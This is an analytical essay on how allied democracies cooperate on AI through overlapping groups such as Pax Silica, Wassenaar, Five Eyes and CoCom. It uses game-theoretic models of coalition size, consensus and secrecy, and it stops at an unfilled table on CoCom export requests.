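# Overlapping Circles of AI Cooperation Among Allied Democracies: Design Options and Precedents

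## What overlapping circles are and which states hold what AI needs

Democracies allied with the United States cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through several overlapping circles. A circle is a group of states that cooperate on a task or set of tasks under shared terms, with or without a treaty. Some circles restrict exports of chips and the machines that make them. Others share intelligence, test AI models or try to secure supply chains. No two have the same members, so a government can work with Washington in one circle and against it in another, as the Dutch government did in November 2026.

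The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, on 24 June, when its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the founding declaration in Washington. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), he presented membership as a gain for the country's trading position. The day before signing, he had met the US commerce secretary and members of Congress to argue against the MATCH Act, a bill that would push allies to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. The Dutch concern was ASML, which makes such machines and earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China. Sjoerdsma said afterwards that such limits must be voluntary, in an interview published in The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH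 act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government had formally rejected the bill by 18 November.

The Dutch wanted to join the first circle, Pax Silica, because it offers them investment and a say in how partners organise supply. They refused the terms of the second because the bill would stop them from deciding which exports need a licence, a decision they regard as their own.

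### Nested, overlapping, hub-and-spoke

Take five states, A to E, and three tasks: limiting exports, sharing intelligence and testing AI models.

In a nested arrangement, all five states test models together. A, B and C also share intelligence, and only A and B also limit exports. Members of an inner circle belong to all the outer ones too, and the inner circles carry heavier commitments.

In overlapping circles, membership depends on the task. Suppose A, B and C limit exports because they make the goods in question. A, D and E share intelligence because their agencies have done so for decades, and A, B and D test models. Each membership makes sense on its own, but C makes machines that smugglers want and has no access to the intelligence about them, which E holds even though it has no relevant exports to restrict. Someone has to pass information between the circles, and in this example only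 A belongs to all three.

The third shape is hub-and-spoke, in which A makes a separate deal with each of the others, and they have few or none among themselves. That takes four agreements per task, or twelve in all. If every pair of states wanted its own agreement, each task would take n(n−1)/2 agreements, or ten for five states. Hub-and-spoke saves paperwork and gives A more bargaining power, since A can offer each partner different terms and the partners cannot easily compare them or bargain together.

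All three shapes exist in AI policy. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that all ten take part in Pax Silica ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's recent term for AI). The ten therefore form a circle nested inside Pax Silica, which also includes the Netherlands. Pax Silica and NATO overlap, since the Netherlands belongs to both, Japan only to Pax Silica and Canada only to NATO. The bilateral deals that Scott and Pan (2026) list as recent American practice in *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, are hub-and-spoke. They include an AI Opportunity Partnership with India and a framework agreement with Japan that partly concerns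 critical materials.

### The supply chain, step by step

The states a circle needs depend on who can supply or withhold the inputs AI runs on. The important inputs are the chokepoints, meaning few suppliers can make them and buyers cannot soon replace them.

The chain begins with minerals such as gallium, germanium and the rare earths. Mines are fairly widespread, and Australia's are a large part of its value to its partners. But China does between 60 and more than 90 percent of the world's processing of critical minerals, depending on the mineral and the stage, according to Benzinga's *US, Allies Move To Strengthen AI Supply Chains* (2026). The range is wide and comes from a financial news service, but even a 60 percent share would make China the one state in the chain that the allied groups are trying to do without and cannot yet.

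Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. It relies on mirrors made by Zeiss in Germany and a light source made by its own subsidiary in California. American and Japanese firms lead in the equipment for most other steps, such as depositing and etching thin layers of material, and Japan also supplies many of the specialised chemicals. American content in foreign goods gives the United States a legal basis for controlling them. Its foreign direct product rule extends US export licensing to goods made abroad with US technology.

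Chip design is largely American. Nvidia leads the market for AI chips outside China, and US firms also make most of the software that engineers use to lay out chips. Britain contributes through Arm, which licenses its processor designs to other companies.

Chip fabrication is concentrated in Taiwan. In the early 2020s, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produced over 90 percent of the most advanced generation of chips, and Taiwanese firms produced about 60 percent of all chips. TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, but it still brings its newest processes into production in Taiwan first. The main alternatives are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

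An AI chip is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American.

The finished chips go into data centres, where they provide the computing capacity, or compute, that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States has the most compute, followed by China. The Gulf states are using their cheap energy and abundant capital to attract AI companies. The chain ends with frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. American companies make the leading ones, and Chinese companies come next.

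The United States is strong in chip design and AI models but depends on others for parts of the supply chain between them. Scott and Pan identify its weak spots as fabrication, high-bandwidth memory, critical minerals and open-source models, and argue that allied suppliers could fill these gaps. Holding a chokepoint does not guarantee bargaining power, however. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor industrial policy weakens its bargaining position. ASML's monopoly belongs to a single firm in a mid-sized country, and it provides leverage only if a government, or a group of them, is willing to use it.

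### Who sits in which group

The table sets out eight groups. A control list is a list of items that members agree to require export licences for. Many of these are dual-use items, meaning goods or technologies with both civilian and military uses. Consensus means that one objecting member can block a decision.

| Group | Founded | Members | Task | Decision rule | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
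| CoCom (Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) | 1949; dissolved 1994 | 17 at the end | Keeping strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China | Consensus | No treaty; members acted through national law |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Control lists for arms and dual-use items | Consensus | No |
| Five Eyes | 1946 (UK and US); all five since 1956 | 5 | Sharing intelligence | No vote; agencies agree among themselves | Agreements between agencies, not a ratified treaty |
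| AUKUS | 2021 | 3 | Nuclear-powered submarines; advanced military technology, including AI | Agreement of all three | Treaty for the submarines; mostly not for AI |
| NATO | 1949 | 32 | Collective defence | Consensus | Yes, by treaty |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | 10 at launch (nine states and the EU) | Methods for testing AI models | Voluntary agreement | No |
| G7 | 1975 | 7; the EU also takes part | Political coordination, including on AI | Consensus | No |
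| Pax Silica | 2025 | 25 signatories in August 2026 | AI supply chains | No common vote; the US State Department coordinates | No |

Two rows need explanation. The network of AI safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The number of Pax Silica signatories varies by source and date. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives seven at the launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. It separately counts the 35 countries backing the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser text about spreading the use of AI. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, written around the June summit, lists 24 countries, and some later lists have 26 states plus the European Union. The EU complicates the count. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission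 signed on behalf of the Union, which has 27 member states. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also signed in their own names, but France did not.

None of the eight groups contains every state that holds a step of the supply chain. China's absence is deliberate. Taiwan is absent despite its importance because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and giving it a seat in an intergovernmental group would come close to doing so. Startmag reports that Taiwan has backed the principles of Pax Silica through a separate joint statement without becoming a signatory. For years it has also modelled its export control list on the EU's, which follows Wassenaar's. A state can therefore copy a circle's rules from outside, but it has no vote on them and hears the reasoning behind them late or not at all.

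Even leaving Taiwan and China aside, most circles lack important states. NATO includes the Netherlands but neither Japan nor South Korea. The G7 includes Japan but not South Korea, and the Netherlands is represented only through the EU. Five Eyes and AUKUS, the circles with the deepest trust, have no member that makes advanced lithography machines, and the United States is their only major producer of high-bandwidth memory. Only Wassenaar and Pax Silica include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands in their own right. These two are currently the least able to oblige their members to act, because Russia belongs to Wassenaar and can block any decision there, and Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration.

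### Allied, democratic, like-minded

Officials describe the natural partners of the United States with three words that sound interchangeable, and each picks out a different set of states.

In the strict sense, allies are states that have a mutual defence treaty. The United States has such treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and the other members of NATO. It has none with India, Israel, Singapore, Taiwan, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. By this definition, four of the nine partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration are American allies. Some American allies are not allied with each other. Japan and South Korea, for example, have no defence treaty between them.

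A group defined as democratic would include India and Taiwan but exclude the Gulf monarchies. The definition also raises doubts about some alliance members. The usual example is Turkey, which has been in NATO since 1952.

There is no test for which states count as "like-minded." Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the term for the participants in Pax Silica, who include Qatar and the Emirates (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026). The European Commission calls the same group "trusted allies and partners." Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who launched the initiative, describes members as aligned rather than allied, as International Intrigue's *Behold Pax Silica* observed. Kazakhstan and Singapore have signed the Pax Silica declaration and also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the counterpart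 that China promotes.

Vague membership terms let organizers invite a state with energy or money to offer and postpone any argument about its politics. But *Pax Silica*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), criticized the unclear criteria for taking part and the vague commitments, while noting that most of the early signatories qualified by hosting a chokepoint. Stricter terms exclude some states that hold what AI needs. A circle limited to treaty allies loses Taiwan's fabrication plants, while one limited to democracies can in principle keep them but loses the Gulf's energy and capital.

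### Choosing partners by task

In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed choosing different partners for each AI policy task in two publications that are now of historical interest. The longer one, *Agile Alliances*, proposed ten initiatives, from preventing the transfer of sensitive technical information to building digital infrastructure in emerging markets, and listed six "optimal partners" and the existing forums for each. The short brief, *An Alliance-Centered Approach to AI*, grouped the programme under three aims: defend against digital authoritarianism, network to pool resources, and project influence over global norms.

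Fifteen states appear on at least one of the ten lists of partners, and none appears on all ten. Japan and the United Kingdom come closest, with nine each. Taiwan and Israel appear only on the list for the initiative on hardware chokepoints, along with South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands. This is the one list that omits the United Kingdom. CSET suggested the Wassenaar Arrangement as one of the forums for this work, but three of the six best partners, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore, do not belong to it.

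The plan also assumed that partners would trust the United States, the state at its centre. In a CSET survey of officials from more than a dozen allies and partners, 80 percent said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Six years later, Scott and Pan described allies as sceptical of American intentions, and Europeans as worried that Washington could one day switch off AI systems they relied on.

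## How the number of members, the depth of their promises and the shape of the groups are linked

A list of ideal partners doesn't show whether they would join a circle or keep their promises once inside. No court can hold a government to an export limit that it no longer wants. Economists found the same problem in pollution treaties, and since the 1990s they have studied self-enforcing agreements, which members keep because leaving would make them worse off. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of such agreements and concludes from both that they can do little. Export limits create the same incentives, because each state loses sales by limiting its exports, while all states benefit from the result, including those that keep selling.

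### Why voluntary agreements stay small

Suppose N identical states can each restrict sales of some good to a rival. Each restriction costs the state that imposes it c in lost trade. It also slows the rival, which is worth b to each of the N states. If m states restrict, each of them gets mb − c, and each of the others gets mb.

Assume that b < c < Nb. A state that restricts alone loses, because it gives up c and gets back only b. If all N states restrict, each gives up c and gets Nb, so all gain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by selling whatever the others do, but if all sell, all are worse off than if all had restricted. A state free-rides when it benefits from the others' restraint without restricting its own sales.

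*Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) sets out the usual way of adding an agreement to this model, which it credits to Barrett. All states decide at the same time whether to sign. The signatories then choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself, which here means selling. With k signatories, each member's restriction brings the group kb and costs it c, so the group restricts only if k is at least c/b.

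An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, conditions that *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls internal and external stability. In this model, the stable size is the smallest whole number at or above c/b. If one member leaves a group of that size, the group falls below c/b, the others stop restricting, and the leaver loses whatever it was gaining. If the group has one more member than that, the others keep restricting after a departure. The leaver then saves c, loses only the b that its own restriction brought it, and gains c − b overall.

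With 20 states, b = 1 and c = 3.5, the ratio c/b is 3.5 and the stable size is four:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (nobody restricts) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 16.5 | no outsiders | 19 |

An agreement among four members is stable because, if one left, the other three would each give up 3.5 to gain 3, so they would stop restraining themselves. A fifth member would leave because it would get 1.5 inside the agreement and 4 outside. Each of the 16 outsiders gains eight times as much as each of the four members. The agreement yields a total of 66 across all 20 states, compared with 330 if every state exercised restraint.

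*Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon 2012) points out that the stable group gets larger as the cost of restraint, c, rises. If c is 1.5, two states sign and the world gets a tenth of the possible gain. If c is 9.5, ten states sign and the world gets half. When c is low, two states can act on their own, and the others can leave the job to them.

Karp and Simon also dispute how widely this pessimism about group size applies. Most earlier models assumed that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, and that this extra cost grows at a steady or increasing rate. Under those assumptions, if benefits are proportional to total effort, a stable group has at most three members. When Karp and Simon dropped the assumption about costs, a stable group could be any size. A member stays if its departure would make the others do much less, and with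 some cost curves this is true of every member of a large group. Chip controls have a similar threshold, because restraint by most suppliers may achieve little until the last important supplier joins.

Governments also have to estimate b, since nobody knows exactly how much a given limit slows a rival. Boucher and Bramoullé studied how such uncertainty affects cautious states. When the states are contributing to something good, such as joint research, each member tends to do less, so it takes more members to make action worthwhile and participation tends to rise. When they are limiting something harmful, such as emissions, each member tends to do more, so fewer members are needed and participation tends to fall. Limits on dangerous exports are more like limits on emissions, because a state outside the agreement goes on supplying the harmful good. If the comparison holds, better shared estimates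 of what controls achieve could bring in members as well as improve the controls.

Real environmental treaties are much larger than the models predict, averaging 25 members according to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. One explanation is that large treaties require little of their members. Harstad offers another, based on treaties that fix emissions but let each country choose how much to invest in green technology. If a country stays out, the rest sign only a short-term agreement and wait for it to join. Short-term agreements discourage investment, because countries that invest can expect to face greater demands in the next round of talks. The prospect of losing that investment keeps countries in. This works only if members set the agreement's length after they know who has joined, which is the order Harstad recommends.

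### What members get and outsiders do not

A coalition can also grow by offering a club benefit, an advantage that members share and can deny to outsiders. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lists four conditions for a successful club. Members must have something to share, each must gain from membership after paying its dues, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost, and none should want to leave.

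The model can also include a benefit g, such as access to scarce chips, which a state receives only while it belongs to the group and restricts. In any group larger than four, a state that leaves still gains c − b but now loses g. If g exceeds c − b, which is 2.5 here, every state prefers to stay and a coalition of all 20 holds. With g = 3, a member of the full group gets 19.5, compared with 19 if it left. With g = 2, it gets only 18.5 by staying, so it leaves. The threshold is the same for 20 states as for 200. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies based on benefits of this kind.

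Someone has to provide g, and doing so is more worthwhile when the benefit costs the provider little. If one of the four original members paid the other 19 states 2.5 each in cash, it would spend 47.5 to raise its own payoff from 0.5 to 16.5, a gain of 16. Permission to buy chips might be worth 2.5 to the recipient and cost the provider almost nothing, as long as there are enough chips. If the group has a fixed stock worth 30 to divide equally, 12 members get 2.5 each, and a thirteenth would bring everyone's share below the threshold. A benefit that members use up therefore supports a smaller group than one they can all enjoy at once.

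Nordhaus tested the idea on climate policy with a model of 15 regions. Club members promised a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. He tried four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. At a zero tariff, no region joined. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 3 percent captured all the possible gain from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5 percent captured nearly all of it. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every region in. With mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target did, because most regions preferred to stay out and pay the tariff.

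The simple model gives the same result. If a stricter agreement doubles c from 3.5 to 7, the benefit needed to keep everyone in rises from 2.5 to 6. A club that deepens its promises without raising the value of membership can therefore produce less total restraint.

Two features of Nordhaus's club may not transfer to AI. He assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but China can do so by withholding processed minerals. His penalty, a small import tariff, also usually benefits the country that levies it, whereas a state that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. That loss is small when other buyers want the same chips, and large when the refused customer is one of the main markets, as China is for ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

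Penalties on outsiders also make it more important who joins first. Barrett (1999) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when members impose trade sanctions on non-members, each state wants to join if enough others do. A club that starts with the main suppliers or the largest markets can make staying out expensive from the first day, while a club of two small economies has little to withhold and may never grow.

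### What consensus costs

We have assumed so far that the members of a coalition agree on everything. Wassenaar, NATO and the G7 decide by consensus, which gets harder to reach as members are added. If each of n members accepts a given proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the proposal passes with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is about 86 percent with three members, 60 percent with ten and 12 percent with 42, the size of Wassenaar. If the group votes again each year with the same odds, the proposal will need 1.2 attempts on average with three members, 1.7 with ten and almost nine with 42, which would be a very long delay in adding a chip to a control list.

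The independence assumption leaves out the ways members influence one another's votes. Allies often follow one another, and if the 42 members voted as three solid blocs, the chance of passing would go back up to 86 percent. Diplomats also rewrite proposals until the doubters can accept them, which improves the odds of passing but usually weakens the text, and they trade votes on one subject for votes on another.

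Other members object on principle, whatever the text says. If 41 states each accept a proposal with probability 0.99 and one hostile state accepts with probability 0.2, all 42 accept 13 percent of the time, about as often as 42 mildly doubtful states would. Without the hostile state, the proposal would pass 66 percent of the time. Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto, is closer to this case, so its size explains only part of its trouble reaching agreement.

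Governments that regard export licensing as their own decision, as the Dutch do, are unlikely to let others outvote them on it, so majority voting would remove most of the problem only in theory. A circle that needs to act quickly on such subjects has to be small or made up of members that already agree.

### Denial, secrecy and common standards

Adding a member somewhat slows a group that decides by consensus, and whether the addition is worthwhile depends on what the group does. The tasks in AI policy are of three kinds: denying a rival something, keeping secrets and setting common standards.

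Denying a rival a good works only if the rival cannot get it elsewhere. Suppose several states can each supply everything the rival wants. If all but one restrict exports, the rival buys from the last one, and the others lose sales for nothing. The group should therefore include every supplier and any state through which their goods could be smuggled. Including other states would add members who could veto decisions without making the denial any tighter.

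In a denial group, a supplier cannot free-ride by staying out, because denial requires every supplier. But a member can profit by selling the rival what the others are withholding, and it earns more the longer they take to notice and start selling too. A denial group therefore needs to monitor trade closely, and it works better with few suppliers. If each member enforces its limits 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all members of a three-state group will be enforcing them 73 percent of the time, compared with only 35 percent for a ten-state group. This favours controls at the chokepoints with the fewest suppliers, such as EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory.

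For many goods, a group that lacks one supplier can still cause a rival delay and expense, because that supplier may not have the capacity to fill every order or its product may be worse. Denial also gives the rival a reason to build its own industry, and if it succeeds, it becomes a supplier that no group can recruit.

When a group shares secrets, each new member adds a place where they can leak. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance per year of a serious leak, independently of the others. A group of five then has about a 10 percent chance of at least one leak in a year, and a group of 32, the size of NATO, has a 48 percent chance. If a leak would do 100 units of damage, a sixth member adds 1.8 units to the expected damage each year, so the intelligence it contributes has to be worth at least that much. If the shared secrets become ten times as valuable, so that a leak would do 1,000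 units of damage, the newcomer's intelligence has to be worth at least 18. A successful group therefore becomes harder to join over time, even for candidates as trustworthy as the founders. This may partly explain why Five Eyes has had the same five members since 1956.

A common standard for testing AI models becomes more useful to its members as more states join, because each country's laboratories can use the others' results. Ten members can make 45 pairwise comparisons, and 20 can make 190. Barrett describes situations like this as coordination games, in which every party wants to do what the others are doing. Members have no reason to leave a standard that everyone else uses, so the group should admit any state willing to adopt it. Getting started is harder, because early adopters have few others to share results with. If a state loses 5 units of benefit by switching to a common test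 and gains 1 for each other state that uses it, it breaks even only once five others have switched. States may also agree that they need a standard but disagree about whose to use.

When a standard is expensive to follow, such as a safety test that delays the release of a profitable model, each state has a reason to be lax while the others are strict, and the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Barrett notes that one treaty can combine a coordination problem with a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing how to measure a model's hacking ability is mostly coordination, but if states agree to hold back models that score too high, each has a reason to break the agreement.

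A single organisation for all three tasks would have to compromise on its size, because its standards would reach few countries if it had three members and it could not keep secrets if it had 40. Separate circles avoid this compromise, but a denial group may still depend on other circles for intelligence about smugglers and definitions of what it controls.

### Whether breadth has to cost depth

One influential argument is that states should start a group with few members and strict promises, then add members over time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) made this case with a model of voting in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. In a simple example, 11 states disagree about how many shipments of a sensitive good each country may send abroad in a year. State 1 wants a limit of one, state 2 wants two, and so on up to 11. If all of them join and decide by majority vote, the limit is six,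 which is what the middle state wants. If only states 1 to 5 join, the limit is three. The founders can admit the others later, as they come to favour a strict limit.

The small group makes deeper promises, but it does not necessarily achieve more. Suppose that without an agreement each state would ship as much as it wants, and that in either group the stricter states would keep to their own lower numbers. A limit of six then removes 15 shipments a year, all from states 7 to 11, while a limit of three among the first five states removes three. The larger group therefore removes more shipments if states 7 to 11 sign, but they may well refuse.

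*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) traced the trade-off between the number of members and the depth of their promises entirely to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. Many treaties have no such rule. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did not require the United States, Japan and Canada to emit the same amounts. It came into force with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of consumption of the chemicals concerned. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began with 23 members and soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world.

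In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member. His example has five states that all want the others to stop polluting. Without a treaty, states 1 to 4 would each emit one unit and state 5 would emit two, for a total of six. If all five sign, state 5 cuts its emissions to 1.34, the proposer to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each, for a total of 2.18. If the first four exclude state 5, it still emits two units, the proposer emits 0.47 and the other three emit 0.33 each, for a total of 3.47. Excluding the reluctant state makes the treaty shallower for most members, because they would have accepted deeper cuts in return for its modest one.

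This result depends on a rule that the whole proposal fails if any invited state refuses. Gilligan acknowledges that this rule removes free-riding, and that state 5 would be better off outside if the other four went ahead without it. His argument therefore shows that broad membership need not weaken the terms of an agreement, but not that reluctant states will sign.

Giving each member separate terms can also lead to repeated renegotiation. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then make one of them a better offer. A majority can overturn any division in this way. A circle in which all members accept the same rule is easier to defend, though harder to join.

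Evidence from trade supports a weaker form of the trade-off. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, by Bearce and Eldredge, uses statistical models of trade between pairs of countries to study GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization. It finds that both institutions did less to promote trade among their members as membership grew. In the working-paper version, Bearce and Eldredge argue that the trade-off can develop as an institution expands, even if there was none when it began. Later members may also have differed from the founders in ways that limited their trade, so size may not be the only cause. Still, the finding is a warning for groups that decide by consensus and recruit quickly.

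Gilligan's distinction helps to sort the AI circles. Export limits come close to requiring identical policies, because a buyer refused by one supplier goes to whichever has the loosest rules. Adding a reluctant supplier is likely to loosen the common limit, but a denial group cannot leave it out. The group has to change that supplier's incentives, with a club benefit or a penalty, before the limit can be strict. Supply-chain projects allow different contributions, so one state can offer minerals, another money and a third a factory site. Such a group can grow without asking less of its existing members, provided that newcomers do not get a veto over everyone else's projects.

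### What many groups cost and what they add

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in charge. Raustiala and Victor applied it in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) to the many bodies that govern the ownership and exchange of seeds and plant genes. AI now has a regime complex too. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that Geith and colleagues counted more than a hundred institutions in 2025 and found only weak differences in function between them.

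The obvious drawback of overlapping groups is duplicated work. Several groups hold meetings on the same subject, and each needs officials who understand chips, intelligence or model testing. The United States can staff them all, but a small government may have one team for everything, so each new group leaves that team less time for the existing ones.

Conflicting rules are more serious. Raustiala and Victor attribute them to states negotiating in different forums, attended by different interest groups, without anyone fitting the resulting rules together. The inconsistencies appear "at the joints between regimes". Seven groups from the previous section's table still operate, which makes 21 pairs whose rules could clash. For example, one group might ask its members to share the details of a dangerous model with partner laboratories, while another treats those details as controlled technology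 that needs an export licence. An official who obeys the first rule may break the second. Raustiala and Victor found that negotiators often avoid open contradictions by writing rules broad enough to allow several readings. Governments then face the same dispute when they have to apply the rules.

When there are several forums, governments can also engage in forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer they want. De Bièvre and Thomann (2010), in *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime*, studied this in intellectual property, which is handled by separate bodies for trade, health, food, plant varieties and intellectual property itself. They trace it partly to differing preferences and partly to the specialisation of government agencies, since trade and health ministries each have their own forum. In AI, a government that dislikes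 a proposed export limit could ask to discuss it in the G7, whose conclusions are not binding, and so appear cooperative without accepting a binding limit.

Gaps between groups' rules are harder to notice than conflicts, because no one complains about a missing rule. For example, a company might rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. An export-control group may consider its work done once the chips have been lawfully sold to the data centre, and a testing group looks only at the finished model. Each group can reasonably assume that the other is responsible for checking who rents the chips.

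Despite these costs, having several groups gives states a way around a veto. If one member blocks a proposal in a large body, the rest can adopt it in a smaller one or through their national laws. A blocking state also gets less in return for its consent in the large body when the others can proceed without it. Rivals can work around a blocked forum too. Guey and colleagues describe how states dissatisfied with existing institutions create new ones to contest the rules, which scholars call competitive regime creation, and they interpret China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in this way.

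Several small coalitions can also hold together where one large coalition would not. If the 20 states in the earlier example, with b = 1 and c = 3.5, form five separate groups of four, all 20 restrict and each gets 16.5. If one state leaves, the other three in its group stop restricting, and the leaver gets 16 from the 16 states that still restrict, so it prefers to stay. In a single group of 20, a leaver would get 19, because its departure would not make anyone else stop.

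The example works only if each small group carries out its threat to give up when one member leaves, which governments may be reluctant to do. It also assumes that restraint adds up across groups, which is true of emissions but not of denial, where all the suppliers have to act together. Nordhaus found a smaller gain when costs rise as countries do more. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and set an average carbon price twice what they would choose alone, but still only a fifth of the efficient level. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* expresses doubt about breaking up the United Nations climate talks into smaller groups. It recommends talks among the 20 or so largest emitters, and predicts that emissions would fall even if those talks split into two or three competing treaties.

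Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether states should govern AI through one central body or many. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, they concluded that fragmentation has drawbacks but also benefits, since competing forums can experiment and adapt. Having two groups that can do the same job might also protect against the failure of one, though it would mean duplicated meetings. If each group had a one-in-five chance of collapsing within ten years, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing both in that time would be only 4 percent.

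The insurance disappears if the groups depend on one another. If a policy needs separate groups for licences, intelligence and testing, the chance that all three last ten years is 51 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single group that does everything. The insurance also disappears if the groups share a point of failure. The United States belongs to every group in the table, and its withdrawal could damage all of them at once. A second group is useful insurance when it can take over the first one's task and does not depend on the same government.

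### Connecting the groups

States can reduce the problems caused by having separate circles without merging them. The easiest way is to share definitions. If the groups that control chips, share intelligence and test models all describe a chip by the same measure of performance, each can understand the others' warnings. Outsiders can use the definition too, as Taiwan does when it models its control list on the EU's. But a shared definition goes out of date for every group at the same time, so some group has to be responsible for it and able to revise it. If that group decides by consensus among 42 members, its delays will hold up the others too.

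Mutual recognition goes further, because each state keeps its own procedure but accepts the results of the others', so a model tested in one member state does not have to be tested again in the rest. This requires the procedures to produce similar results, even if they work differently. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) calls this "functional equivalence" and sees it as a way for middle powers to cooperate and bargain together. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry or expertise to affect AI, and "minilateral" coalitions are small ones with a particular purpose. Recognition also allows another form of forum shopping, because companies will take their models to the most lenient laboratory whose results the others accept. The members therefore need a minimum standard and the right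 to stop recognising a laboratory that falls below it.

Observer seats help fill gaps in membership. An observer attends meetings and receives papers but has no vote, so a state that makes chipmaking tools could follow the discussions of a group it has not joined. Observers do not make decisions harder to reach. If a proposal needs the consent of all ten members and each accepts with probability 0.95, it passes 60 percent of the time with or without five observers. Making those five full members would reduce the figure to 46 percent. However, observers can leak as easily as members. On the earlier assumption of a 2 percent risk per state, adding five observers to a five-member intelligence group would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 10 to 18 percent. Such a group would do better to warn the outside state about a particular smuggler than to give it a seat.

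## Agreeing what not to export: from CoCom to controls without Russia

CoCom, the Cold War committee that limited exports to the Soviet bloc and China from 1950 to 1994, was the longest-running denial group among American allies. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It had 15 members by 1953 and 17 after Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s.

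### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty, and its members may never have put their understanding in writing. They had a gentlemen's agreement that each would use its own export laws to apply whatever controls all of them had agreed on. According to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress, they kept the arrangement quiet to spare European governments a political fight at home and to make Soviet retaliation less likely. Washington disclosed the committee's existence in 1953, but the committee never published its lists.

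American money also helped. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A 1951 law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states. Aid was thus a large club benefit. Washington never cut anyone off, and by 1955 the aid was worth less than the trade. CoCom lasted another 39 years, so aid cannot be the only reason members stayed.

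The committee met in permanent session in Paris. Its delegates were mid-level diplomats and technical specialists, and it had a secretariat of about a dozen people. They kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with possible military uses. Most of the arguments were over the industrial list, which had three levels. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items without the committee's permission. They could sell a second group up to a fixed quantity, and a third if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

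The members reviewed the lists every few years, and every change required unanimity. For the 1979 review, governments had to submit proposals at least four months in advance, and others could reply with counterproposals. Two rounds of negotiation followed, and an agreed list took effect after 60 days.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask its own government for an exception. The government took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, where any other member could stop the sale. The rules gave members 18 days to decide, with an automatic extension of two weeks and further weekly extensions if the requesting government agreed. The Office of Technology Assessment reports what happened to the requests:

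| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Refusals as a share of decisions |
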